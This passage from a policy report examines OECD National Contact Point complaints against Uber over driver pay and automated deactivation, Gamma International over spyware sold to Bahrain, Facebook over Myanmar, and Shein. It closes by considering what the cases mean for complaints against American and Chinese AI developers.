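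The rule only works if the body can withhold something its members value. Bonsucro's leverage came from the reputational value of membership, and a forum that only hosts discussions would have less. That difference would matter for an AI industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Even when membership is valuable, leverage is limited because members can leave. Mitr Phol left in 2011, and Bonsucro had the most influence over it when it wanted to return. Expelling a member also gives up leverage, and the Guidelines treat ending a relationship as a last resort.

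Other NCPs may not follow the British reasoning, and the UK NCP considers each complaint on its own merits. Corcione argues that the reasoning should extend to the auditors who issue certificates, since companies need a certificate to display a sustainability label. The German and Italian NCPs accepted complaints against two such auditors, TÜV Rheinland and RINA, but neither NCP decided whether the auditor was responsible. In February 2024 IDI and two groups working on Myanmar took a similar argument to the American, British and Dutch NCPs. They complained about MSCI, FTSE Russell and S&P Dow Jones, which compile the indexes behind many funds that investors regard as socially responsible. OECD Watch lists the status of the complaint against MSCI as "filed".

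## Uber: a finding on pay and automated deactivation after talks failed

In May 2025 the Dutch NCP found that Uber had fallen short of the Guidelines on drivers' pay, the blocking of their accounts and its dealings with their representatives. The two sides never entered mediation, so the NCP examined the complaint itself. Part of the complaint concerned software that helps decide which drivers may work, and the NCP had no power to inspect that software.

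The International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of more than twenty driver organisations, filed the complaint on 6 April 2021. It alleged that Uber had not carried out adequate due diligence on drivers' health and safety, their earnings and hours, or its practice of blocking and "deactivating" accounts, which shuts drivers out of the app temporarily or permanently. According to the OECD's record of the case, IAATW also accused Uber of failing to monitor how the COVID-19 pandemic affected drivers and of communicating poorly with them and their representatives.

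*Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (van der Neut, 2025), a Dutch labour lawyer's commentary on the case, says that IAATW wanted a framework agreement committing Uber to due diligence and giving IAATW and its affiliates a part in it. This demand is harder to compromise on than the Bukavu workers' claim against Heineken, because two sides can meet halfway on a sum of money, but Uber has to either accept or reject IAATW as a regular counterpart.

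### A Dutch case about drivers in seven countries

The complaint named Costa Rica, India, Nigeria, Panama, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. India, Nigeria, Panama and South Africa do not adhere to the Guidelines and have no NCP. Uber's global headquarters are in the United States, which has an NCP, but the Dutch, Costa Rican, British and American NCPs agreed that the Dutch NCP should lead because an Amsterdam company, Uber B.V., is the contracting party for drivers in several of the countries. Uber had also chosen the Netherlands as the place of arbitration for those contracts. The American NCP took a supporting role.

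The Dutch NCP published its decision to accept the complaint on 15 June 2022 (the date on its *Eerste Evaluatie van de melding van IAATW vs Uber Technologies*, 2022), 14 months after IAATW filed it.

### Why mediation never began

Both sides accepted the NCP's offer of good offices but then failed to agree on the terms of reference, which set the ground rules for a mediation, such as which issues it covers and who takes part. The OECD lists breakdowns at this stage among the reasons complaints end without agreement.

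Van der Neut attributes the failure to a lack of trust between the parties. IAATW's president, Biju Mathew, blames Uber. In IAATW's press release *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), he said that Uber had not agreed to mediation and had instead signed "secret contracts" with other unions, which no worker had seen or ratified. This is compatible with the OECD's account, since a company can accept good offices in principle and then hold out over the terms. But talks about terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which side held out. Uber did have partnerships with other unions, which probably gave it less reason to grant a rival federation the standing it wanted.

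The NCP ended its good offices and examined the issues itself. It published the final statement on 21 May 2025, more than four years after the complaint. Cases concluded that year took about 29 months on average. The OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026), a notice on the Dutch office's latest peer review, reports that stakeholders praised its handling of complaints as professional and thorough, but that the number and complexity of its cases contribute to delays.

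### What the NCP had to work with

Uber pointed to its partnerships with unions that were not parties to the complaint. Before filing, IAATW had spent more than eight months recording detailed testimonies from members of seven affiliates. Such testimonies can show what message a driver receives when an account is deactivated, whether it gives a reason, and whether anyone answers an appeal, but not how the software weighs a customer's rating or flags a trip as suspicious, or how often it is wrong. Uber holds that information and did not have to hand it over.

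The NCP also held that it did not need to decide whether drivers are employees or self-employed, a question disputed in courts in several countries, and that doing so was outside its mandate. The 2011 edition of the Guidelines, which applied to Uber's past conduct, refers to workers "employed by the multinational enterprise", which on its own might seem to exclude self-employed drivers. But the official commentary adds that companies should still follow the due diligence recommendations where there is no employment relationship. The 2023 edition, which the NCP used for its recommendations, refers simply to workers.

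Leaving open whether drivers are employees turned out to be prudent. Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* reports that on 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, reversing the direction of a lower court. A finding that relied on employee status would now be harder to defend. Van der Neut considers the Uber case the first time that the NCP had established a breach concerning self-employed workers in such detail.

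### Pay and the living wage

On earnings, the NCP found that Uber had not done the due diligence the Guidelines expect, because there was a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, defines a living wage as what a worker needs to give a family a decent standard of living, given the country's circumstances and normal working hours.

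The finding concerns a risk, and the OECD's summary gives no estimate of the size of the gap in any country. The NCP didn't need one, because it faulted Uber for what it had failed to do about the risk. Van der Neut reads the statement as treating a living wage as an objective standard for due diligence, even for people who are formally self-employed.

The NCP recommended that Uber choose a reliable and recognised method for calculating a living wage, adapt it to platform work, and draw up a roadmap with milestones and deadlines, country by country or region by region. It also recommended that Uber report regularly on its progress, according to eri.kz's *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases*. Adapting the method could be the hard part. The ILO's definition assumes normal hours, but a driver's hours include time spent waiting for a fare, and the result depends heavily on whether the method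 counts that time. Because Uber would choose the method itself, it would have some room to pick one that makes its pay look better.

### Deactivation

Uber may deactivate a driver for reasons including a criminal offence, harassment or fraud. The NCP accepted that blocking an account can be necessary, but recognised that it can badly damage a driver's income. It concluded that Uber's due diligence should cover this risk whatever the driver's legal status.

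It then measured Uber's practice against three requirements, and Uber fell short on them:

- Transparency. The NCP saw significant shortfalls in what Uber told drivers, and recommended that it define clearly what behaviour it expects, what can lead to deactivation and what other rules apply.
- Non-discrimination. The NCP treated the use of AI in deactivation as a material risk, and the OECD's summary refers to "alleged racial bias".
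- Access to a grievance mechanism. Drivers should have a legitimate channel through which they can appeal against a deactivation.

IAATW's affiliate in Panama described the recommendations as also including human review of decisions. The OECD's summary does not mention this.

The finding doesn't depend on proof of the alleged bias in Uber's software. An NCP could establish such bias only by comparing how the software treated drivers of different races, which would take data on a large number of decisions. Drivers can lose their livelihood when they are deactivated, and automated decisions carry a known risk of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a company that uses such decisions should therefore look for that risk, reduce it and give the people affected a way to object. An outsider can judge much of this from the company's published rules, its statements to the NCP and drivers' experiences.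 The UK NCP had reasoned similarly about Bonsucro's checks on Mitr Phol.

Because the complaint procedure is so slow, a verdict on Uber's process, such as whether drivers can find out why they lost their accounts and contest the decision, stays useful for longer than a verdict on its software. Uber could have changed the software many times between 2021 and 2025, so a verdict on one version might have been out of date when it was published.

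Uber could follow most of the NCP's recommendations and still run a system that blocks the wrong people. It could publish clear rules and open an appeals channel without making the software any more accurate. Appeals would correct some of the errors, but a pattern of bias is hard to see from one driver's case. To find it, someone would have to audit the decisions in bulk, and the NCP could only hope that Uber would do so as part of its due diligence.

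### Engagement with drivers

The Guidelines expect companies to consult the people they affect, and the NCP held that this requires communication in both directions. Telling drivers about changes individually through the app does not meet that requirement. The partnerships with other unions did not satisfy the NCP either. It found that Uber had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions about their rights and working conditions. It recommended that Uber work systematically with independent unions at every level from local to international, including by involving them in drawing up the roadmap on pay.

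Van der Neut questions how this fits with the freedom to conduct a business, which both Uber and self-employed drivers can claim, and whether unions can properly speak for self-employed drivers at all. The second doubt applies to IAATW as much as to the unions with which Uber signed agreements. The NCP's preference for independent unions doesn't settle which of them a company should talk to when they disagree.

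The OECD's summary records no separate finding on drivers' safety or on the pandemic, although IAATW had complained about both.

### After the finding

The NCP could not order Uber to do any of this. Van der Neut lists other ways a finding can affect a company: bad publicity, a poor result in the environmental and social audits that some investors use, pressure from campaigners, and arguments in a civil lawsuit, where a judge might use the Guidelines to decide what an open legal standard requires. The ILO's annual conference was about to discuss a possible binding convention on platform work, and IAATW urged delegates to write the NCP's recommendations into it.

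The Dutch NCP had said it would follow up one year after the final statement, in May 2026. In June 2026 the OECD's record of the case still described the follow-up as upcoming, and the NCP does not appear to have published one since. There is therefore no official account of whether Uber has adopted a living-wage roadmap or changed how drivers can appeal. The NCP was also years late with its follow-up in the Heineken case.

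### What a regulator and the courts could establish

More is known about deactivation in Europe, because drivers there also used data protection law. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

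Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The two regulators investigated, and the Dutch authority concluded that no human had taken part in certain deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice of the fine. Some were temporary blocks for suspected fraud, for instance when the system decided that a driver had taken a needless detour to raise the fare. Others followed low customer ratings and could be permanent.

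Uber disputes this and has appealed. It said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's Reuters story, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority considers that Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, but nothing links that change to the NCP.

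The regulator also looked mainly at process, asking whether a person took part in the decision. It didn't have to prove that the software was inaccurate or biased either. Unlike the NCP, it had a precise legal rule to apply and the power to get evidence about what happened inside the company. If a company assures an NCP that staff review every deactivation, the NCP has no comparable way to check.

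Even courts have struggled to get this information out of Uber. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* describes cases that the non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought for British and Portuguese drivers. A Dutch appeal court ruled that several of Uber's decisions were automated, including fraud scores and some deactivations, and that the drivers were therefore entitled to know the logic behind them. Uber argued that it should not disclose more because of trade secrets, and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions. It later incurred a €584,000 penalty for not providing the transparency the court had ordered, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Since Uber resisted a court order despite that penalty, it would have had little reason to give the same information voluntarily to an NCP.

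The legal route was slower and narrower than the NCP process. The regulator took about six years from the French complaint to the fine, about two years longer than the NCP took over its case, and the appeal is still to come. The fine concerned incidents in Europe and did not cover drivers' earnings, whereas the NCP also dealt with pay and consultation, for drivers as far apart as Lagos and Montevideo.

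## Gamma International: a complaint about secret sales of surveillance software

In December 2014 the UK NCP found that Gamma International UK Limited, which sold spyware to governments, had breached the Guidelines by failing to adopt a human rights policy, carry out due diligence or cooperate properly. It could not establish the main charge, that Gamma had supplied its spyware to Bahrain and that the authorities there had used it against activists. Gamma would not say whether Bahrain was a customer, and the NCP had no power to make it answer. Unlike in the Uber case, where nobody outside the company could examine the software, activists had a copy of Gamma's spyware, but they had no record of who had bought it.

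### The complaint

Five organisations filed the complaint on 1 February 2013: Privacy International, Bahrain Watch, the Bahrain Centre for Human Rights, Reporters Without Borders and the European Centre for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR). FinFisher is malware that lets its operator record a target's private conversations and read their correspondence and address books. The UK National Contact Point (2013) summarised the complaint as alleging that Bahrain's authorities had used FinFisher on pro-democracy activists who had broken no Bahraini law, and that security forces had then detained these activists and tortured some of them.

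The complainants also objected to what Gamma did after a sale. FinFisher needs regular updates to get past new security software, and they said Gamma could have made the product useless in Bahrain by withholding them. They also demanded remote deactivation. Gamma replied that no customer would buy a surveillance system that the supplier could shut down remotely. This is a fair answer to that demand, but a supplier can stop sending updates without a remote switch.

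According to Amnesty International UK's *Obstacle course* (2016), a study of how the UK NCP handles human rights complaints, the organisations wanted Gamma to end its dealings with Bahrain, stop exporting FinFisher to repressive governments, publish a human rights policy and disclose its government contracts. They also asked the NCP to investigate whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain.

### What the malware could prove

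Activists reported receiving the malware in April and May 2012. One of them belonged to a complainant organisation, and another member of that organisation analysed the malware. The analysis found features similar to those Gamma advertised and links to trade names and websites registered to Gamma. The server behind the malware still seemed to be receiving regular updates, which the analysts thought probably came from Gamma.

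Bloomberg reported the link to Gamma on 25 July 2012 and the company's denial two days later, according to a list of court exhibits from Privacy International (2018). The managing director of Gamma's German branch said that it had not sold the product to Bahrain and that the activists might have received a stolen copy of a demonstration version. A stolen copy would be unlikely to get regular updates from the manufacturer, but the analysts had only inferred that the updates came from there.

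Analysing the malware could show who had made it, but the complainants needed contracts, invoices or support records to show who had bought it, and Gamma held those. Bahrain's security forces held most of the evidence about whom they had watched and why they had arrested those people.

The NCP accepted the complaint in June 2013 anyway, though it noted that neither side had provided direct evidence of a supply to Bahrain. It kept every cited provision open for examination, partly because Gamma had offered nothing to clarify its relationship to the alleged abuses. According to Amnesty International UK, this was the only one of 25 human rights complaints filed with the UK NCP between September 2011 and February 2016 that the NCP accepted in full.

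Amnesty contrasts the Gamma complaint with one by the legal charity Reprieve, which alleged that a BT fibre optic cable between two American military bases supported drone strikes in Yemen. The NCP rejected Reprieve's complaint because the charity could not prove that the drone operations needed the cable. Amnesty considers the standards the NCP applied to the two complaints inconsistent. The difference may be partly because Reprieve relied on public material, while the Bahraini activists had the malware itself.

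### Why Gamma would not answer

Gamma said that it sold FinFisher only to the police and security forces of sovereign states, and that its contracts required it to keep their identities secret. It therefore would not confirm or deny that any country was a customer. Its lawyers had also advised it to limit contact with the complainants, because Gamma believed they were pursuing other legal action against it.

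Gamma had another reason to be careful, because the NCP passed every document it received to both sides. Any customer records that Gamma submitted would presumably have reached the organisations it expected to face in court. An independent expert bound to secrecy could have checked the records without disclosing them, but only if Gamma had agreed to give access.

Still, confidentiality does not fully explain the silence. The head of the German branch had already told journalists that the company had not sold to Bahrain. If the group could deny the sale in the press, it is hard to see why its British company could not deny it to the NCP.

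Both sides agreed to mediation and met once, in September 2013. OECD Watch reports that Gamma sent an outside lawyer who had no authority to make decisions and did not know the technology. The complainants wanted to discuss the substance of the complaint, while the lawyer wanted only to agree on further dates. According to ECCHR's account in Amnesty's study, the mediator was partly to blame for not contacting the parties beforehand to settle an agenda. Several weeks of letters achieved nothing more, and the NCP began its own examination after receiving the mediator's report in December.

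### Where the findings stopped

The NCP was "reasonably certain" that the malware was Gamma's, since nobody had challenged the technical analysis. It also saw a "strong circumstantial case" on the abuses, according to the passages Amnesty quotes from the final statement. It based this on the analysis, accounts from people detained by Bahraini agencies, media reports and a 2009 Bahraini regulation on access to communications. But it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain. ECCHR's *Gamma/FinFisher* reports that the NCP attributed this to its lack of investigatory powers.

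The complaint had cited eleven provisions of the 2011 Guidelines. The NCP found breaches of seven, which OECD's *Supplying of surveillance equipment in Bahrain* lists by paragraph. (II refers to the chapter on general policies and IV to the one on human rights.)

| What the Guidelines expect of a company | Paragraphs | Breach found |
|---|---|---|
| Respect human rights | II.2, IV.1 | Yes |
| Carry out due diligence | II.10, IV.5 | Yes |
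| Have a policy commitment to human rights | IV.4 | Yes |
| Encourage business partners to act responsibly | II.13 | Yes |
| Provide for remedy or cooperate in it | IV.6 | Yes |
| Avoid causing or contributing to harm, and address it | II.11, IV.2 | No |
| Try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its business | II.12, IV.3 | No |

The four provisions on which the NCP made no finding all require a connection between the company and a particular harm, and in this case that connection depended on the sale. The NCP could judge most of the other provisions without knowing who Gamma's customers were.

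Gamma supplied some of the evidence against itself. It gave the NCP a draft human rights policy for the whole group and said it was not yet convinced the policy could work. Because the policy was only a draft, Gamma had not made a commitment, regardless of who its customers were. On due diligence, the NCP recommended that Gamma consider international evidence and British government advice "and not just sanctions", which suggests that the company had checked little beyond whether sanctions applied.

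The finding on remedy is less secure. According to Privacy International (2015), the NCP faulted Gamma for failing to provide for or cooperate in legitimate remedy processes. Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation of Human Rights* adds that the NCP thought Gamma's lawyer had "raised obstacles" to the complaint and saw a lack of good faith. These are reasonable criticisms of Gamma's behaviour, but they stretch the text of paragraph IV.6, under which companies should cooperate in remedy where they "identify that they have caused or contributed to" harm. Gamma had not identified any such role. In the later Bonsucro case, the same NCP found no breach on remedy because Bonsucro had neither caused nor contributed to the evictions.

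The NCP recommended that Gamma broaden its due diligence, join industry schemes for good practice, communicate more openly and cooperate with official remedy processes if it learned that customers had misused its products. The company had stopped actively trading in 2013, though it still existed legally, so the NCP invited the wider Gamma Group to take note of the recommendations.

### What came out later

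In August 2014, when the NCP had drafted its final statement but not yet issued it, Bahrain Watch reported on a leak of Gamma's files. The files appeared to show communications with a Bahraini customer from 2010 to 2012, according to the UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International against Gamma* (2016). Privacy International told the NCP that this supported the allegation that Gamma had supplied Bahrain during the 2011 unrest.

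If the files are genuine, they largely support the complainants' account of the sale and make the stolen-copy explanation very unlikely. They don't by themselves prove that the spyware led to any particular arrest or to torture. Bahrain Watch was one of the complainants, although the files it reported on were Gamma's own. The NCP mentioned the leak in its follow-up but did not reopen the question of whether Gamma had supplied the spyware.

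The complainants had meanwhile also gone to authorities with stronger powers. Privacy International had sent a 186-page dossier to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which enforces export controls, and HMRC had refused to say whether it was investigating Gamma. In May 2014 a court declared these blanket refusals unlawful, according to Privacy International. The court did not decide whether Gamma had exported anything illegally.

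In October 2014 Privacy International also made a criminal complaint to the National Crime Agency on behalf of three Bahraini activists who had asylum in Britain. It alleged that Bahrain had used FinFisher to spy on them while they were living in the UK, as Privacy International's *NCA Bahrain Hacking* describes. It argued that this was unlawful interception under British law and that Gamma had been an accessory, according to Citizen Lab (2014). In February 2016 the agency was still investigating both this complaint and one made earlier in 2014.

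By then the NCP had finished its follow-up. It had emailed both sides in November 2015, and only Privacy International replied. Gamma had also refused to show its human rights policy to Privacy International or the BBC, which had both asked for it in connection with a report on the group's links to Ugandan government agencies. The NCP concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)" on the recommendations. It called the refusal to engage "an individual choice", since other security companies had not suggested that good practice was impossible in their business. The only consequences it could name were further complaints and suspicion from people who deal with the company.

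### The German office and Trovicor

The same groups brought a parallel complaint in Germany against Trovicor, a Munich company they accused of maintaining surveillance technology in Bahrain. Like Gamma, Trovicor said its contracts barred it from discussing individual clients, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted.

The evidence of a business relationship was arguably stronger than in the British case. According to Privacy International's *German OECD National Contact Point unwilling to investigate role of German company*, a spokesman for Trovicor's predecessor, Nokia Siemens Networks, had admitted involvement in Bahrain, and Trovicor had never denied it. But the German NCP considered the allegations about Bahrain insufficiently substantiated. It offered to mediate only on the company's general due diligence, according to the OECD's *Alleged human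 rights violations in Bahrain*. The complainants refused the offer in January 2014, and the NCP closed the case that May.

Miriam Saage-Maaß of ECCHR argued that in such a secretive business it was unreasonable to expect victims to supply "the complete chain of evidence". The objection is strong at the initial assessment, where a claim only needs to be plausible. The British office also made findings only on process, but it first examined the evidence about Bahrain and published its assessment of that evidence. In Germany, the complainants would have had to drop their main allegation before the talks began.

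### How far silence protected Gamma

On 26 February 2015, Privacy International called the British decision a "watershed moment" and the first finding of its kind against a seller of surveillance technology. There is a good case for this view. The decision means that a company selling spyware to governments should have a human rights policy and look into its customers, and that it can't avoid these duties by keeping the customers secret. Later complainants can use the same argument without proving a sale.

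But Privacy International regretted that the NCP had not investigated more actively, believing that this would have quickly confirmed the sale. That seems optimistic, because although the NCP could ask other government departments for information, export officials had no licence application from Gamma on file as of September 2012, and HMRC was refusing to discuss the matter.

The NCP could have concluded from the malware, the circumstantial evidence and Gamma's refusal to answer that the company had probably supplied Bahrain. Amnesty points out that the NCP's procedures set no standard of proof for a breach. The NCP did something similar in another case, when it counted a lack of evidence against Bonsucro, but the question there was whether Bonsucro had carried out its own checks, which it should have been able to document. If an NCP treated every refusal to name customers as an admission,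 it could wrongly blame a company that was honouring a confidentiality clause and had never made the sale.

Gamma therefore had little reason to disclose anything that would hurt it. Its silence drew criticism for poor cooperation, but records confirming the sale could have led to a finding that it had contributed to the abuses in Bahrain and should help to remedy them.

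## Facebook and Shein: which country's office hears the complaint

Which office hears a complaint can affect how far it gets. The British NCP examined the allegations about Gamma and Bahrain, while the German NCP declined to examine very similar allegations about Trovicor. Rohingya refugees complained to the Irish NCP about Facebook in December 2021. The complaint moved to the US NCP six months later, and that office does not appear to have published anything about it since. Two French members of parliament complained about the online fashion retailer Shein in June 2023. Shein is headquartered in Singapore, which has no NCP, but the French NCP took the complaint and found several breaches within 27 months.

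### What the refugees asked for

In 2017 military operations in Myanmar drove about 750,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The military and others had used Facebook to incite violence against them, and a UN fact-finding mission called the platform's role in spreading hate speech "significant". On 9 December 2021, 16 young refugees from the camp at Cox's Bazar filed a complaint against Facebook, whose owner is now called Meta. OECD Watch lists four alleged breaches:

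- Facebook did not carry out adequate due diligence on its business in Myanmar.
- It contributed to the human rights violations of 2017 through what it did and what it failed to do.
- It had no policy commitment to human rights in 2017, and the one it later adopted falls short of the Guidelines.
- It provided no remedy, although it had contributed to the harm.

The refugees wanted mediation and, above all, for Facebook to pay for education in the camp. They had already asked the company for $1 million, according to a joint statement by Global Witness and three other groups. Facebook's director of human rights, Miranda Sissons, replied that the company could not fund the programmes because they lacked "a more direct link" to its products. Facebook also said it did not directly engage in philanthropy. The refugees answered that they were asking for a remedy, not charity. Facebook's net income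 in 2017 was almost $16 billion, so the cost can hardly have been the obstacle, but a payment described as remedy would have implied that the company was responsible.

The claim to a remedy depends on the second alleged breach, that Facebook contributed to the harm, because a link to the harm would not be enough. Contribution is also the hardest of the four to establish, as it was in the Gamma case. The refugees had better evidence than the Bahraini activists, since Facebook had admitted that it did not do enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. They also didn't need a finding to get the money, since Heineken paid its former workers without one.

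### From Dublin to Washington

Myanmar does not adhere to the Guidelines, so there was no NCP where the harm occurred. The refugees chose Ireland because Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for operations everywhere outside the United States and Canada. They said it made the policies for Myanmar, too. Ireland was also a good place to put public pressure on the company. Thousands of people there joined a campaign for the education fund, and Frances Haugen, a whistleblower who had worked at Facebook, backed the refugees on a visit to Dublin.

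On 1 June 2022 the complaint moved from the Irish NCP to the US NCP. The two offices had been coordinating on the initial assessment, and Ireland kept a supporting role, according to the OECD's database entry *An NGO & a social media company*, which does not name Facebook. The entry gives no reason for the transfer, but the most likely one is that Meta has its headquarters in California. NCPs increasingly prefer that the headquarters country lead, even when the problem arose in another adhering country. According to the OECD, the headquarters country's NCP led 57% of such cases in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

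The transfer was not inevitable. The Dutch NCP led the case against Uber, another American company. The Irish NCP received a complaint in June 2025, discussed it with the US NCP and kept the lead, as it reported in the OECD's *National Contact Point Reporting Questionnaire 2025*. One possible difference is that anyone could check the contracts Uber's Amsterdam company had signed with the drivers, while establishing where Facebook made its decisions about Myanmar required knowing how the company worked internally.

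In November 2025 the OECD's database still listed the complaint as in progress, and OECD Watch lists it as filed. The US NCP may have accepted it without publishing the decision and started confidential talks. But the complaint is almost five years old, about twice the average duration of cases concluded in 2025.

### What the US NCP does when a company won't talk

The French NCP's rules let it decide whether a company has followed the Guidelines if it considers this relevant. The US NCP's recent practice gives complainants less reason to expect such a finding. In August 2024 it published a statement on Strategos, a Delaware-registered holding company that had apparently bought mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Three former mineworkers wanted Strategos to ensure that several thousand people dismissed without compensation in 1997 received a remedy.

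The US NCP considered the central allegation plausible and thought Strategos was apparently linked to it. It wrote to Strategos by post and email, and the Colombian NCP visited the company's office in Bogotá, but Strategos never replied. The US NCP then declined to accept the complaint because an offer of mediation would be "pointless" without contact. It still made recommendations to Strategos, but it did not make a finding.

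Strategos is an extreme case, and Meta would be easy to find. But the reasoning treats mediation as the main purpose of accepting a complaint, so a company that doesn't want to talk has little to fear. OECD Watch considers that the OECD's procedures require an NCP to assess the issues even if a company declines mediation, and it rates the American office's compliance as only "Partial" in its scorecard, *NCP US*.

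The US NCP also received 16% of all complaints filed with NCPs from 2023 to 2025, the largest share of any country, while the Irish NCP received 2%. In 2025 the Irish NCP had two full-time and two part-time staff and could pay for outside mediators and translators when it needed them. It still reported difficulty meeting the time limits.

The Irish office was not clearly more independent than the US one. It is part of the enterprise ministry's trade division, although it says that ministers play no part in its decisions on complaints. The US NCP is in the State Department, and OECD Watch credits it with being outside a ministry focused on the economy, trade or investment. That is a little generous, since the NCP is in the department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs.

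### Lawsuits alongside a complaint

The transfer also moved the complaint to a country where Facebook was already facing a lawsuit over the same events. On 6 December 2021, three days before the refugees filed their complaint, Rohingya living in the United States had brought a class action in California, and a law firm had given notice of a British lawsuit. The refugees argued that the matter should not be left to the courts, because courts are often limited in the remedies they can order and the children in the camp could not wait for long litigation. Their argument about delay is now much weaker, since the complaint has itself taken so long.

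The US NCP has a history of declining to act because of lawsuits. A 2010 Human Rights Watch review found that it often cited "parallel proceedings" as a reason not to act, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the sample reviewed, the office had issued only one final statement. It has since become more active, and it mediated its first agreement in 2015, according to Global NAPs' *United States*.

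Its criteria still gave lawsuits considerable weight in 2024. It used the 2011 list of criteria for the initial assessment in the Strategos case, partly because its own procedures still quoted that version. Two of the six criteria on that list concern the law and other proceedings, compared with one on the 2023 list. However, there is no public evidence that the California case has held up the refugees' complaint.

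In January 2025 Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya survivor of the violence, tried another route by asking the US stock market regulator, the SEC, to investigate whether Meta had misled shareholders about its role in Myanmar, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice Initiative Supports Rohingya Survivor in SEC Complaint Against Meta* (2025).

### How France reached Shein

Shein began in Nanjing, China, in 2012, and most of the products it sells still come from Chinese factories. Two members of the French parliament, Dominique Potier and Boris Vallaud, complained about the company on 20 June 2023, according to the French NCP's *Specific Instance "SHEIN en France"* (2023), though the OECD's annual report gives 30 June. They relied on published investigations. Greenpeace had tested 47 Shein products and found that 15% exceeded EU limits on hazardous chemicals. The Swiss group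 Public Eye had reported working weeks of up to 75 hours at Shein's suppliers.

The French NCP took the case because Shein sold clothes online, delivered them to French customers, advertised in France, and opened temporary shops in cities including Paris and Lyon. *Intertwining Legal and Voluntary Sustainability Disputes*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the NCP's authority came from these sales and not from where Shein was based or incorporated. France could therefore act even though Shein's regional headquarters is in Dublin. Former Belgian members of parliament filed a second complaint with the Belgian NCP in December 2023, and the two offices kept in touch.

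The NCP's authority came from sales in France, but its examination also covered factories in China. A company that sells in an adhering country may therefore have to answer there for how its suppliers treat workers elsewhere.

Shein met the NCP and handed over documents about its supplier audits, but insisted that the complainants not see them. Shein and the complainants held one mediation meeting, on 17 February 2025. According to the final statement by the French NCP (2025), they still disagreed about Shein's fast-fashion model and every allegation in the complaint. Ten days after the meeting, the NCP began its own examination. It sent Shein more questions and had French embassy staff in six countries collect public information about the group's structure and activities. An NCP without investigatory powers can still use other parts of its government to gather information.

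The NCP adopted its final statement on 18 September 2025, and the OECD dates its publication to 29 September. It found that Shein did not comply with several recommendations on human rights and employment, or with the chapters on the environment and consumer interests. It also criticised the company's due diligence and lack of financial transparency. The NCP based much of this on what Shein had failed to show. For example, Shein said it carried out 3,900 supplier audits in 2023 but did not publish how it weighted the results, so outsiders could not tell how much forced labour or excessive hours affected a supplier's rating. The NCP had harder evidence on the environment, because Shein's greenhouse gas emissions had almost doubled between 2022 and 2023.

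Other proceedings helped this complaint. In July 2025, while the NCP was finishing its work, the French government announced that a Shein company had accepted a €40 million fine for misleading customers about discounts and environmental claims. The NCP cited the fine in its conclusion on consumer interests. The consumer protection authority had investigated the company's practices with powers the NCP lacks. An NCP that stops work whenever another authority takes up a matter gives up this kind of evidence.

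Shein disputes the NCP's analysis. The NCP credits its procedure with encouraging the sustainability reports and supplier policies that Shein published during the case. The procedure may have helped, but new European laws on reporting and due diligence were pushing Shein in the same direction. A committee of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, also cited the NCP's finding in a text criticising Shein, Amazon, AliExpress and Temu.

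### When the company moves

The Congolese mineworkers' complaint against Strategos was their third attempt to hold an owner responsible for the same dismissals. In 2016 former workers complained to the Canadian NCP about Banro, the Canadian company that had owned most of their former employer. The NCP made recommendations in 2017, but in 2018 Banro went through bankruptcy and moved its legal home to the Cayman Islands. The NCP noted in 2019 that the company no longer had meaningful economic ties to Canada.

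In 2021 the workers complained to the US NCP about Gramercy, an investment firm with an interest in the mines. Gramercy sold that interest in January 2023, before the NCP had finished. The workers reached Strategos 26 years after the dismissals.

This can happen even when a company isn't trying to avoid an NCP. Mines change hands for many reasons, and each NCP took well over a year to deal with its case. Because a complaint is tied to a particular company, complainants can lose most of what they have gained after a sale or a move. A complaint based on sales in a country, like the one against Shein, is less exposed to this risk because the company would have to stop selling there to escape the complaint.

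### American and Chinese companies

Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China, and complainants face opposite problems in the two countries.

An American company always has an NCP in its home country. Registration alone can be enough to count as American, since Strategos appeared to have nothing in the United States except its incorporation and a mailing address in Delaware. If the harm happens in a country without an NCP, the complaint will probably go to the US NCP, even if the complainants file it in Europe. They have a better chance of keeping it elsewhere if the harm happened in another adhering country or if a foreign subsidiary had a documented part in it, as Uber's Dutch company did. Neither is a guarantee, because the NCPs decide among themselves which of them handles the complaint.

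China does not adhere to the Guidelines, so a Chinese company has no NCP at home. Complainants must show that it operates in an adhering country. But a Chinese company that sells widely in Europe may face complaints at several NCPs, and complainants can start with one that issues findings.

Few complainants have used this route so far. About five of the complaints closed in 2025 (9%) concerned companies based outside the adhering countries, and none of those closed in 2024 did. The Irish NCP has also completed a case about Temu, another marketplace with Chinese origins.

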